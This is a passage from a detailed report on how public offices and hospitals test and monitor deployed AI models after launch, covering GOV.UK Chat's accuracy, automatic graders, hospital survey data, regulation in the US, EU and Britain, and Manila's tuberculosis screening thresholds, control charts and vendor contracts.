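The overall figures for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, are hard to interpret without such a breakdown. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Subject experts and automatic tools assessed the answers, and incomplete answers counted as inaccurate. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the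 questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team changed the model, the search and how the assistant handles unclear questions between those tests. The rise therefore shows that the whole service improved, but not how much each change contributed. The team tested a move from website users to app users in the pilots, and now monitors live answers. The published results don't break down accuracy by language, part of the United Kingdom or month, although rules on matters such as free childcare differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

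Outside tests could fill some of these gaps. In *New GOV.UK chatbot*, LITRG, a group that advises people on low incomes about tax, reports mixed results on common tax questions in May 2026. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released a set of questions based on GOV.UK and plans to add Welsh and keep the answers up to date.

### Building a fixed set of questions

The most useful test is a fixed set of local questions with answers that local experts have agreed on. The questions should come from the people who will use the service. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions by voice in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were incomplete or unclear, linguists checked the transcripts and translations, and doctors and senior nurses wrote answers.

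An office can also adapt an existing test set. For the Japanese test, a language model drafted the changes, and specialist doctors rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The doctors were still essential because they found criteria that contained a Japanese term but described a service that doesn't exist in Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics, including an eight-point penalty for good first-aid advice.

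Some answers are simple to check. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives the example of asking for the maximum monthly benefit for a single person and looking for "$292" in the reply. SNAP updates its amounts every year, so each expected answer in the test set needs a source and a review date. Otherwise, the test will eventually mark correct answers as wrong. The test set should also include the same question in different dialects, since an eligibility rule doesn't depend on how the claimant writes.

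The office should rerun the set before every planned version change, after every change in the rules and at regular intervals in between, because the provider may not announce its changes. Between reruns, the office can use a much cheaper test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single word or part of a word and tests whether these probabilities have changed. It can detect a single step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Like other drift detectors, it can't show whether the answers have become worse, and it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

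A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the office should ask each one several times. When it compares two versions on the same questions, the margin of error from this random variation is

1.96 × √(2v / (questions × repeats))

where v is the average of p(1 − p), and p is the chance of a correct answer to each question. Suppose the model always answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and gets the other 50 right half the time. Then v is 0.0625. Asking each question once gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points, and asking five times reduces it to 2.2. The repeats don't make the 200 questions more representative of what the public asks, so the office should add recent questions from time to time and report their results separately.

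### Checking an automatic grader

Five answers to each of 200 questions require 1,000 assessments. Rutunda and colleagues paid their experts $9.17 per assessment, and at that rate grading each version would cost over $9,000. Many testers therefore use another language model to grade the answers.

To check a grader, testers compare its verdicts with people's, often using *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

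kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Hausa study, the two raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 82.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.22. Most answers were not harmful, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 78%. Nearly all the disagreements arose because the raters had no rule on whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harmful. An office should settle such rules before it judges a grader against its staff.

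In Japanese, the best automatic grader agreed with the verdicts doctors reached after discussion at a kappa of 0.70. Before that discussion, individual doctors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.51. But when Fu and Liu (2025) tested five graders in 25 languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the graders' verdicts were often inconsistent between languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

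*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which LLM graders and people agreed very little on which of two answers was better in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but ranked the models similarly overall. An LLM grader may therefore help an office choose between models even in a language where the grader can't reliably identify individual bad answers.

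Graders can also favour a particular style. In HealMed, average scores were lower for expert-revised questions than for raw machine translations in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suspect that the grader preferred literal translations. A grader with that preference could penalise an assistant for writing natural Swahili.

An office should therefore have native speakers grade a random sample of answers in every language it serves, and use their grades to correct the automatic score, as with an audit sample. If the grader is a hosted model, it can change too. The office can regrade a saved batch of answers at each test to tell whether the assistant or the grader has changed. Hisada and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a grader they could run on their own computers.

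## Who is responsible for checking a model after launch?

Many organisations have never made anyone responsible for the checks described so far. The best evidence comes from US hospitals, because a national survey records whether they test their models.

### What US hospitals check

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis of 2,425 hospitals that answered a survey in 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both. Paige Nong, who led the analysis, points out that rural and poorer hospitals tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may be designed for very different patients. These hospitals are therefore more exposed to distribution shift and less likely to check for it.

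A newer round of the survey shows some improvement. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. The table covers those hospitals.

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
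|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The 61% and 44% in the earlier analysis are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models", so they probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also used the 2024 answers, but included hospitals whose models were not connected to their electronic records. In this wider group, 53% monitored most or all of their models after launch, and 33% did none of the three checks for most of their models.

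These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only about half of those invited replied, and they assessed themselves. A hospital that briefly looks at a model once a year can give the same answer as one that audits it every month. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, yet 18% of respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias.

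### Why nobody does the monitoring

Three-quarters of the hospitals in the 2024 survey named more than one body as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models. Shared accountability could also mean that each body assumes another is checking.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including doctors, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models degrade, but none described a well-funded, structured plan for maintaining them.

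Each group had a reason to leave monitoring to someone else. A machine learning researcher thought that checking a model in use was not a researcher's job. Others thought hospital IT departments were the obvious choice for this work, but were too busy keeping old systems running to recalibrate models. Hospitals often rely on clinicians as the last safeguard, which one legal expert compared to sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper.

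Clinicians are badly placed to notice a decline in a model's performance because each sees few cases. Suppose 50 doctors each see 20 patients a year with a certain disease, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Each doctor would then average four missed cases a year instead of two, and might not learn of them all. But about one doctor in eight would have four or more missed cases in a year even without the decline. The decline is obvious only to someone who adds up the whole hospital's results, where missed cases rise from 100 to 200 a year.

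Vendors and hospitals each have only part of the evidence needed to check a model. The vendor knows what data it trained the model on and when it changed the software, but it usually can't see what happened to the patients. The hospital has the patients' outcomes but may not know that the software has changed.

Some organisations may also prefer not to check their models after launch. Owens and colleagues argue that a hospital is not always liable for harm it never knew about, which gives it a reason to avoid systems that would reveal the harm. They call this *strategic ignorance*. Their interviews show that people put speed ahead of maintenance, but can't establish how often a hospital avoids monitoring to protect itself. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts and referrals.

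One participant suggested copying the rules for hospital laboratories. In the United States, a laboratory must validate even an approved test locally, name a responsible director and accept inspections. Similar rules for AI would give each hospital one person to ask, although that person would still need staff and outcome data.

### Legal duties

Most legal duties fall on the manufacturer or vendor. These are the main ones in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain:

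| Rule | Who must act | On what evidence | Must results be given by region or site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device incident reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries, and for manufacturers also malfunctions | No |
| US plans for software changes | Manufacturers that choose to file a plan | Tests set out in the plan | No general rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance data from the system's whole lifetime | No |
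| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Their own use, compared with the provider's instructions | Own use only |
| Device surveillance rules in Great Britain | Manufacturers | Incidents, complaints and other experience from use | No |

Rules that rely on staff to report incidents are poorly suited to distribution shift. Staff know to report an X-ray machine that explodes, but if software starts to miss 20% of TB cases instead of 10%, each missed patient goes home with a normal result, and staff have no obvious incident to report.

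### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the software and how the company will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can then change an approved device without a further application if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

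A hypothetical company might plan to retrain its TB software on images from new X-ray machines and release the updated version only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of cases. If the FDA agreed to the plan, the company could make that update without applying again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry out each change exactly as planned.

The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and revised it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance is not binding. An FDA official quoted in Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* described a draft that considered geography, age, gender and ethnicity in testing and monitoring. Considering geography demands much less than reporting accuracy for each hospital.

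A change plan covers updates that the manufacturer chooses to make. It doesn't require anyone to check for shifts in the patients or cameras when the software stays the same. A second FDA document, in draft since January 2025, addresses monitoring more directly by recommending how manufacturers should describe it when they apply to sell a device (RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing this document among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so it was still a draft in October 2026.

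The FDA has also asked the public which performance measures, data sources and monitoring methods to use (Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). Regulators are still asking these questions, which helps explain why so few devices come with a surveillance plan.

Evidence from before launch is often limited too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. Lunde warns that FDA clearance often makes it possible to sell a device in poorer countries, where it may not be validated locally.

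### The ECRI project

The FDA is now paying for independent evidence from hospitals on how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, announced the monitoring contract on 3 December 2026. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that hospitals across the country will be invited to join an advisory group and supply 12 months of operating data. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish performance dashboards online for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals.

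According to Yesil's short blog article *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026), hospital recruitment for the monitoring project will end in March 2027. If hospitals start collecting data when they join, the last ones won't have a full year of data until spring 2028. The project creates no duty to monitor, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so many will probably remain outside it.

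Which hospitals take part will matter as much as how many do. If most volunteers are large teaching hospitals, the dashboards will show how devices perform where staff already check them. The dashboards would show more about regional failures if ECRI also recruited small rural hospitals and reported their results separately.

ECRI also runs a network where staff report problems with devices, and in August 2026 it expanded the network to cover AI errors. Such reports can reveal a sudden fault quickly, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

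### The European Union and Great Britain

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the vendor, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers may supply some of this data. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk.

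The Act's rules on geography apply mainly before launch. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the place where the system will be used, as far as is necessary for its purpose. A provider could meet this requirement in 2026 and still have no duty to publish separate accuracy figures for Sicily and Sweden in 2029.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. An office should confirm the date in the current consolidated text before it relies on a vendor's duty to monitor. The EU's separate medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

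In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to run a surveillance system for each product and to report serious incidents to the MHRA, in most cases within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The British rules don't require a hospital to measure the accuracy of software it has bought.

Health services can add their own conditions. Yesil's site reports that draft guidance would limit NHS use of five prostate imaging tools to a two-year trial. Unlike an open-ended purchase, a trial with an end date forces someone to review the evidence.

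Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight from the approval stage to real-world use during 2026. He expects this to help only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring.

### Welfare, courts and farming

Medical device law doesn't apply to a proxy means test, an arrest prediction or a monsoon forecast. It also doesn't cover many of the models hospitals use, such as those for billing and scheduling.

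The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing a person's risk of offending and helping judges to apply the law. Farm advice and weather forecasts are not on the list. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 suggest that some uses of linear regression fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A proxy means test based on linear regression, a common kind of model in welfare, might therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a more complex test, although both lose accuracy at much the same rate.

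In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. That category covers many decisions about benefits and law enforcement. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run much of the welfare system and most criminal courts.

California's penal code has a more specific rule for courts. It requires each pretrial services agency that uses a risk assessment tool to validate it at least once every three years, for accuracy and for bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency, not the vendor, has this duty, so the results should reflect local conditions. Three years is still a long time if arrest patterns change as quickly as they did in Chicago.

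British public bodies have a duty to consider equality in everything they do. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty. The ruling concerned discrimination, so a model that became equally inaccurate for everyone might not breach the same duty.

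Most of the poverty models in this field are used in low- and middle-income countries, where none of these laws applies. There, any duty to retest a model has to come from national law, the ministry's rules or a donor's funding conditions.

### Should the vendor or the office do the checking?

Professional bodies differ more in emphasis than in principle. The American Medical Association wants developers, healthcare organisations and physicians each to answer for their own part, and argues that physicians can't be expected to prevent harm from decisions they don't control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, has called for manufacturer accountability and wider use of change plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

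Vendors have the expertise, and they can combine results from many customers. Suppose a TB product runs in 100 clinics that each see 20 cases a year. One clinic would need seven years to collect the 139 cases needed to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. If the clinics shared their laboratory results, the vendor could measure the average sensitivity across all the clinics to within about 1.3 points in one year.

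A failure at a single clinic could still go unnoticed in that average. Vendors also have a commercial interest in the result and can choose a favourable definition of the outcome. The choice of definition made a large difference in the sepsis studies.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues for testing each model on the population it will serve. But a duty to test locally takes a far larger share of a small clinic's budget than of a university hospital's. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas already check their models least. If the law required a full validation from each of them, some would probably give up useful software, and others would file reports they didn't have time to do properly.

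Hospitals that build their own models have the same conflict of interest as vendors. Half of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 had built at least one themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed separate rules for models built in academic medical centres. He would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

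The most workable way to divide responsibility is by who holds the evidence. The vendor can announce every software change and report accuracy by site, combining small sites that have similar patients and equipment. The office can supply a sample of true outcomes, and a body with no stake in the sale can check the vendor's calculations. Small offices could share the cost of a monitoring service. Current law requires only parts of this, so an office that wants the rest has to write it into the contract.

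The office using a model has to keep the authority to intervene, whatever the contract provides. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. A nurse may need to override a single result at once, while different people may need to decide whether to suspend the software across a ward and when it is safe to use again. If a hospital hasn't named them, the model can keep scoring patients even after a report confirms that its accuracy has fallen.

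## How can an office with little technical staff test and monitor a model?

A small office can do much of the testing and monitoring with a spreadsheet, some laboratory tests and one person with time to review the results. A tuberculosis programme in Manila shows how much an office can learn from simple counts and what those counts miss.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, began screening people in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, in May 2022. A truck with a digital X-ray machine went out about three times a week. For the first five months, radiologists read the X-rays on site and sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. In October 2022 the programme introduced version 7 of CAD4TB.

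*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose its first threshold without new laboratory work. The team ran the 641 old X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have led to as many referrals as the radiologists made. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

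The truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 referrals a day from the software, so the programme could not keep referring more than about 35% of the people screened. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. The team also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them.

After nearly eight months, the team compared what different thresholds would have meant for the people who had scored 28 or more:

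| Threshold | Laboratory tests | TB cases found | Cases lost compared with 28 | Tests saved per case lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2%) | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 (8%) | 37 |
| 60 (manufacturer's advice) | 639 | 252 | 88 (26%) | 18 |

The team moved to 32 in July 2023. The share of people referred fell from 32.6% to 24.7%, and the share of tests that were positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%. From October 2022 to October 2023, the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

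The share of screened people with confirmed TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. Losing 2% of cases would have lowered it only to 4.8%. Chance could explain the rest, but referrals also fell further than expected from the table, to 24.7% instead of about 26.7%. The people who came from July onwards may have been somewhat healthier, for example because the truck visited different neighbourhoods.

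The study also included interviews with 15 staff and officials. Staff lost confidence when the software gave a low score to an X-ray that looked abnormal to them, and gained it when they saw test results broken down by score. Some accepted missed cases because people whose symptoms persisted would probably come back. That reasoning doesn't apply to people without symptoms, who made up 26% of the TB cases in a 2016 national survey.

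The programme doesn't know how many cases it missed, because people who scored below the threshold normally had a laboratory test only if they reported symptoms. There were 5,386 people who scored below the threshold while it was 28. If one in 200 of them had undetected TB, the programme missed 27 cases and found 94% of the total. If one in 100 did, it missed 54 and found 88%. The study's sensitivity figures, 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32, include only cases that a test confirmed. The two figures must also come from different groups of people, because raising a threshold can't increase sensitivity within one group.

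Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a practical guide from about 2021, describes a method that would fill this gap. The office sets a rough threshold, tests a sample of people, adjusts the threshold, and adds each new sample to the earlier ones until it reaches its target. If the target is a certain sensitivity, the samples have to include people with low scores. An office could start as Manila did and test a few of them from the first week.

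The guide advises against the easiest option, which it calls "set and forget". It cites a study from Bangladesh in which version 7 of CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 85% at a threshold of 70. In Manila, a threshold of 60 would have found only 74% of the known cases among people who scored 28 or more, although a lower threshold should find more cases.

### Was the early rise more than chance?

A *control chart* plots one figure for each week or month, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. For a share p of n people, the usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

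p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a baseline of 35% and 400 people a week, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the limits are about 28% and 42%. If nothing has changed, the weekly figure will fall outside them in about three weeks in 1,000, or once every seven years.

Manila's 37.5% rate came from 33 referrals among 88 people. With so few people, the limits are 20% and 50%. A rate of 35% would have produced 31 referrals, so the apparent rise was two referrals. Even with 400 people, 37.5% would have been within the limits, and it would have taken about 3,300 people to put it outside them.

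The programme also had good reason to expect a referral rate above 35%, because it had deliberately set the threshold below 27. In the old set of X-rays, about nine people scored in each one-point band around 27. If that pattern continued down to 25, the programme would have referred about 38% of the people in that set at the new threshold. The early figure is therefore not evidence that the patients or the software had changed.

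Raising the threshold was still reasonable because the team did it to protect the laboratory. A laboratory that can handle 30 samples is overloaded when 33 arrive, even if the extra three are due to chance. To justify a change made for accuracy, the office would need true outcomes from people on both sides of the threshold. It should record the reason for each threshold change, since a fall in referrals looks the same on a chart whether staff raised the threshold or the software started missing cases. It should also set a new baseline for the chart after each deliberate change.

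Capacity also needs to be somewhat above the average number of referrals, because the number varies from day to day. At Manila's referral rate of 32.6%, a day with 87 people would produce 28 referrals on average, but about three such days in ten would produce more than 30. At a rate of 24.7%, only one or two such days in 100 would.

Control charts detect large changes faster than small ones. With 400 people a week, a real rise from 35% to 45% has an 87% chance of crossing the limit in the first week, but a rise to 40% would take about five weeks on average to cross it. A common extra rule is to investigate when eight weeks in a row fall on the same side of the baseline. This catches smaller changes but causes more false alarms.

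A site that screens 50 people a week would have limits of 15% and 55%, which are too wide to be useful, so it should plot monthly figures instead. If a truck visits one neighbourhood at a time, weekly figures will also vary more than the formula predicts. If several of the first 20 weeks fall outside the limits for no apparent reason, the office should widen them.

### A minimal monitoring plan

The plan starts with a named owner and a deputy, who have time set aside for the work and the authority to suspend the model. They don't need to be statisticians, but they need someone to call when a result is unclear.

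Each month, the owner records four figures for every site and X-ray machine, along with the software version and threshold in use:

| Monthly figure | What a sudden change can mean |
|---|---|
| Share of images the software rejects | A fault in the machine, or a new operator |
| Share of people above the threshold | New software, a new machine or different patients |
| Share of referred people with a test result | Laboratory delays, or people who don't return |
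| Share of tests that are positive | A change in how common TB is, or in the model's accuracy |

In Manila, at least 97% of referred people had a test result at every threshold, so the share of positive tests was fairly reliable. If only 60% had a result, that share could change just because different people came back.

The figures are more useful together. If referrals rise and the share of positive tests falls, the software may be scoring everyone higher. If referrals fall and the share of positive tests rises when nobody has moved the threshold, the office should check whether a software update is causing missed cases. The change in CAD4TB versions in KwaZulu-Natal produced this pattern.

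These figures don't measure missed cases, so the plan also needs a random audit sample that includes people the model did not flag. Staff shouldn't choose these people by hand. Each month, staff could draw a two-digit number and invite people below the threshold whose registration numbers end in it, up to a fixed total.

Hospitals that let software report normal X-rays without a radiologist would need a similar check. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that these hospitals could no longer audit the software against radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software reported as normal. This costs less than laboratory tests, but it can't find disease that radiologists also miss, so a TB programme should run laboratory tests on at least some people with low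 scores.

Certain events should trigger a retest even if the monthly figures look normal:

- a new software version, X-ray machine or image setting
- a new site, or a new group of people such as prisoners or miners
- a different laboratory test, which changes the label
- an epidemic, disaster or large movement of people

The *stop rule* should contain numbers that staff agreed before seeing any results. Suppose the office audits 40 unflagged people a month and can accept one in 200 of them having TB. Its rule might be to stop relying on low scores if the audit finds four or more cases in six months. The audit has about a 3% chance of triggering this rule in those six months if the true rate is one in 200, and a 71% chance if the rate has risen to one in 50.

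The last part is a manual fallback, which the office should try before it needs it. In Manila, the radiologists' figures cover about 30 people a week, while the truck later screened around 240. At two minutes per X-ray, reading 400 a week would take a radiologist about 13 hours. An office without that much radiologist time could screen fewer people and start with those who have symptoms.

A welfare office can follow the same plan, treating rejected households as the unflagged cases. Each check requires a long interview about consumption, so the office might audit once a year and after any drought or sharp rise in prices.

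### Hours and cost for one district

A hypothetical district illustrates the effort involved. It screens 400 people a week for 50 weeks a year, or 20,000 in total. The software refers 7,000 of them, and the laboratory finds 900 cases. Staff time costs $10 an hour, and a laboratory test costs $15, including transport.

| Task | Hours a year | Laboratory tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures and charts | 60 | 0 | $600 |
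| Audit of 40 unflagged people a month | 160 | 480 | $8,800 |
| Weekly rescoring of a fixed set of images | 25 | 0 | $250 |
| Quarterly review by three people | 24 | 0 | $240 |
| One retest after a change of version or machine | 40 | 100 | $1,900 |
| Total | 309 | 580 | $11,790 |

This comes to about six hours a week and 59 cents per person screened. It adds 11% to the $105,000 the district already spends on testing the people it refers. The total excludes the first local validation, which can require thousands of tests where TB is rare.

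Laboratory tests make up most of the cost, and a year of them gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the 480 audit tests find three cases, the district can estimate that it missed about 80 among the 13,000 people it did not refer. Sensitivity would then be an estimated 92%, with a plausible range of 79% to 98%. The audit can reveal a serious failure, but it is too small to detect a decline of a few percentage points.

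Pooling samples could make the audit cheaper. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces its first recommendations for a cost-saving way to pool sputum. If the laboratory mixed samples from four people and retested them separately only when the mixture was positive, the 480 people would need about 132 tests, saving around $5,200. But mixing dilutes the bacteria, and people with low scores may have few to begin with, so the district should check that pooling doesn't miss cases among them.

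### What to demand in a contract

An office can follow this plan only if the vendor tells it when the software changes, gives it the scores and lets it run tests. The office should agree on these terms with the vendor before signing the contract, when it has the most influence.

Stop TB Partnership warns that suppliers release new versions regularly, sometimes every year, and that users need new data to set the threshold for each version. It advises buyers to make sure new versions cost nothing extra. In its price list from about 2021, updates came with support packages. Three years of extended support cost $522 for one product and $11,475 for CAD4TB, so an office should compare products on the cost of updates as well as licences.

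The contract should also require the vendor to name the exact version it supplies. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Report on the Test Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening* (2024) covers qXR, the product used in Uganda, and lists the version as "Not provided by the developer". The college's 2024 report of the same title on another product, RadiSen AXIR, lists the version as "Not specified". A hospital that buys either product can't tell whether the results apply to the version it receives.

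An office can borrow wording from WHO's draft *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024). The draft lists what manufacturers must submit to get their TB software onto WHO's list of prequalified products. They must give the version and its release date, and describe what changed since earlier versions, why, and how they tested each change. If they rely on tests of an earlier version, they must explain why the results still apply. An office can ask its vendor for the same information, although WHO did not design the document for procurement.

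WHO's *Q&A* (2025) tells manufacturers of prequalified laboratory tests to report significant changes and obtain approval before releasing the modified product. A software contract could similarly require the vendor to give 60 days' notice of a change and keep the old version running until the office has tested both versions on its fixed set of images.

Access to scores means that the office can export a file with a numeric score for every image, along with the date, machine and software version. If the software shows only "TB" or "no TB", an office can't repeat what Manila did with its 641 old X-rays. The right to test should let the office use its own images and share the results with other buyers and independent testers.

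A single district has little bargaining power, so a ministry or a group of districts should negotiate for all of them. Buying together can also reduce the price. In the Stop TB Partnership's list, a CAD4TB licence cost $12,750 for buyers of fewer than ten and $10,200 for buyers of 50 or more.

### Sharing the monitoring

Districts can also share the monitoring. In a *federated* system, each hospital keeps its patients' data and sends only summary figures to a central service. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this at two large hospital groups in the British National Health Service. To simulate live use, they ran 898 old chest X-rays at one site and 564 at the other through two commercial products. Results reached a central dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

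The service monitored the software without using true diagnoses. It looked for unusual images, tracked how often each product reported each finding, and measured how often human readers accepted the software's results.

At the first site, it marked 78 of the 898 images as unusual, most of them because of poor positioning, medical devices or other visible problems. Flagging such images could help staff take better X-rays. But the number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the cut-off was set to catch roughly the most unusual tenth of images.

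The service also raised four alarms about the products' findings, such as one product reporting hardening of the aorta less often than expected. Neither vendor had updated its software. The researchers ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance.

Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Their agreement with the software stayed at about 72% at one site and rose from about 70% to 83% at the other. The readers at the second site may have started to trust the software too much or learned when it was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which without true diagnoses.

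The study shows that two hospital groups can connect such a service to their systems, but not that the service would detect a real loss of accuracy, because nobody knew whether accuracy had changed. The researchers did not measure costs or staffing, or test what hospitals would do after an alarm. Several of them work for the company that makes the platform. They also lost the second site's data on images and findings, because the system deleted it after 30 days, before anyone extracted it. A contract for any monitoring service should specify how long the service keeps its records.

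Small offices can get some of the benefits without a special platform. Suppose ten districts send their monthly figures to one analyst. If referrals jump in all ten at once, a software update is the likely cause. If they jump in only one, the analyst can ask about that district's machine and patients. If each district audits 40 people a month, the ten together would also produce almost as many results in a month as one district collects in a year.

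### National test sets

A country can also test products centrally, so that each office has less testing to do itself. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand keeps a set of 1,012 chest X-rays from five institutions in four regions. Three specially certified radiologists read each image independently, and the majority decided whether it showed TB.

Because every product scores the same images, the results are easy to compare. The table combines the Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Test Report CAD4TB Version 7* (2025) with its *Test Report MOPH AI CXR Version 1* (2026), which covers a product from the Thai company Cariva:

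| Product and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, manufacturer's threshold (60) | 84.4% | 95.8% |
| CAD4TB, threshold chosen on these images (46) | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| MOPH AI CXR, manufacturer's threshold (0.229) | 95.0% | 90.9% |

At the manufacturers' thresholds, the Thai product appears to find far more cases than CAD4TB, mostly because of where those thresholds are set. With CAD4TB's threshold lowered to 46, the Thai product found only six more of the 585 cases and raised one more false alarm. A buyer who looked only at the recommended settings could reject a product that just needed a lower threshold.

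The college warns against using a threshold of 46 in a clinic without local calibration, and the Manila figures support this. In Manila, that threshold would have missed between 26 and 49 of the 340 known cases (8–14%), compared with 6% in the Thai images.

The Thai set is also easier than real screening in some ways. It leaves out people with HIV and poor-quality images, so it can't reveal problems with either. Its labels are radiologists' opinions, so TB that doesn't show on an X-ray doesn't count as a missed case. And because 58% of its images show TB, 93% of the images the Thai product flagged were true cases, compared with fewer than 10% if the prevalence were 1%.

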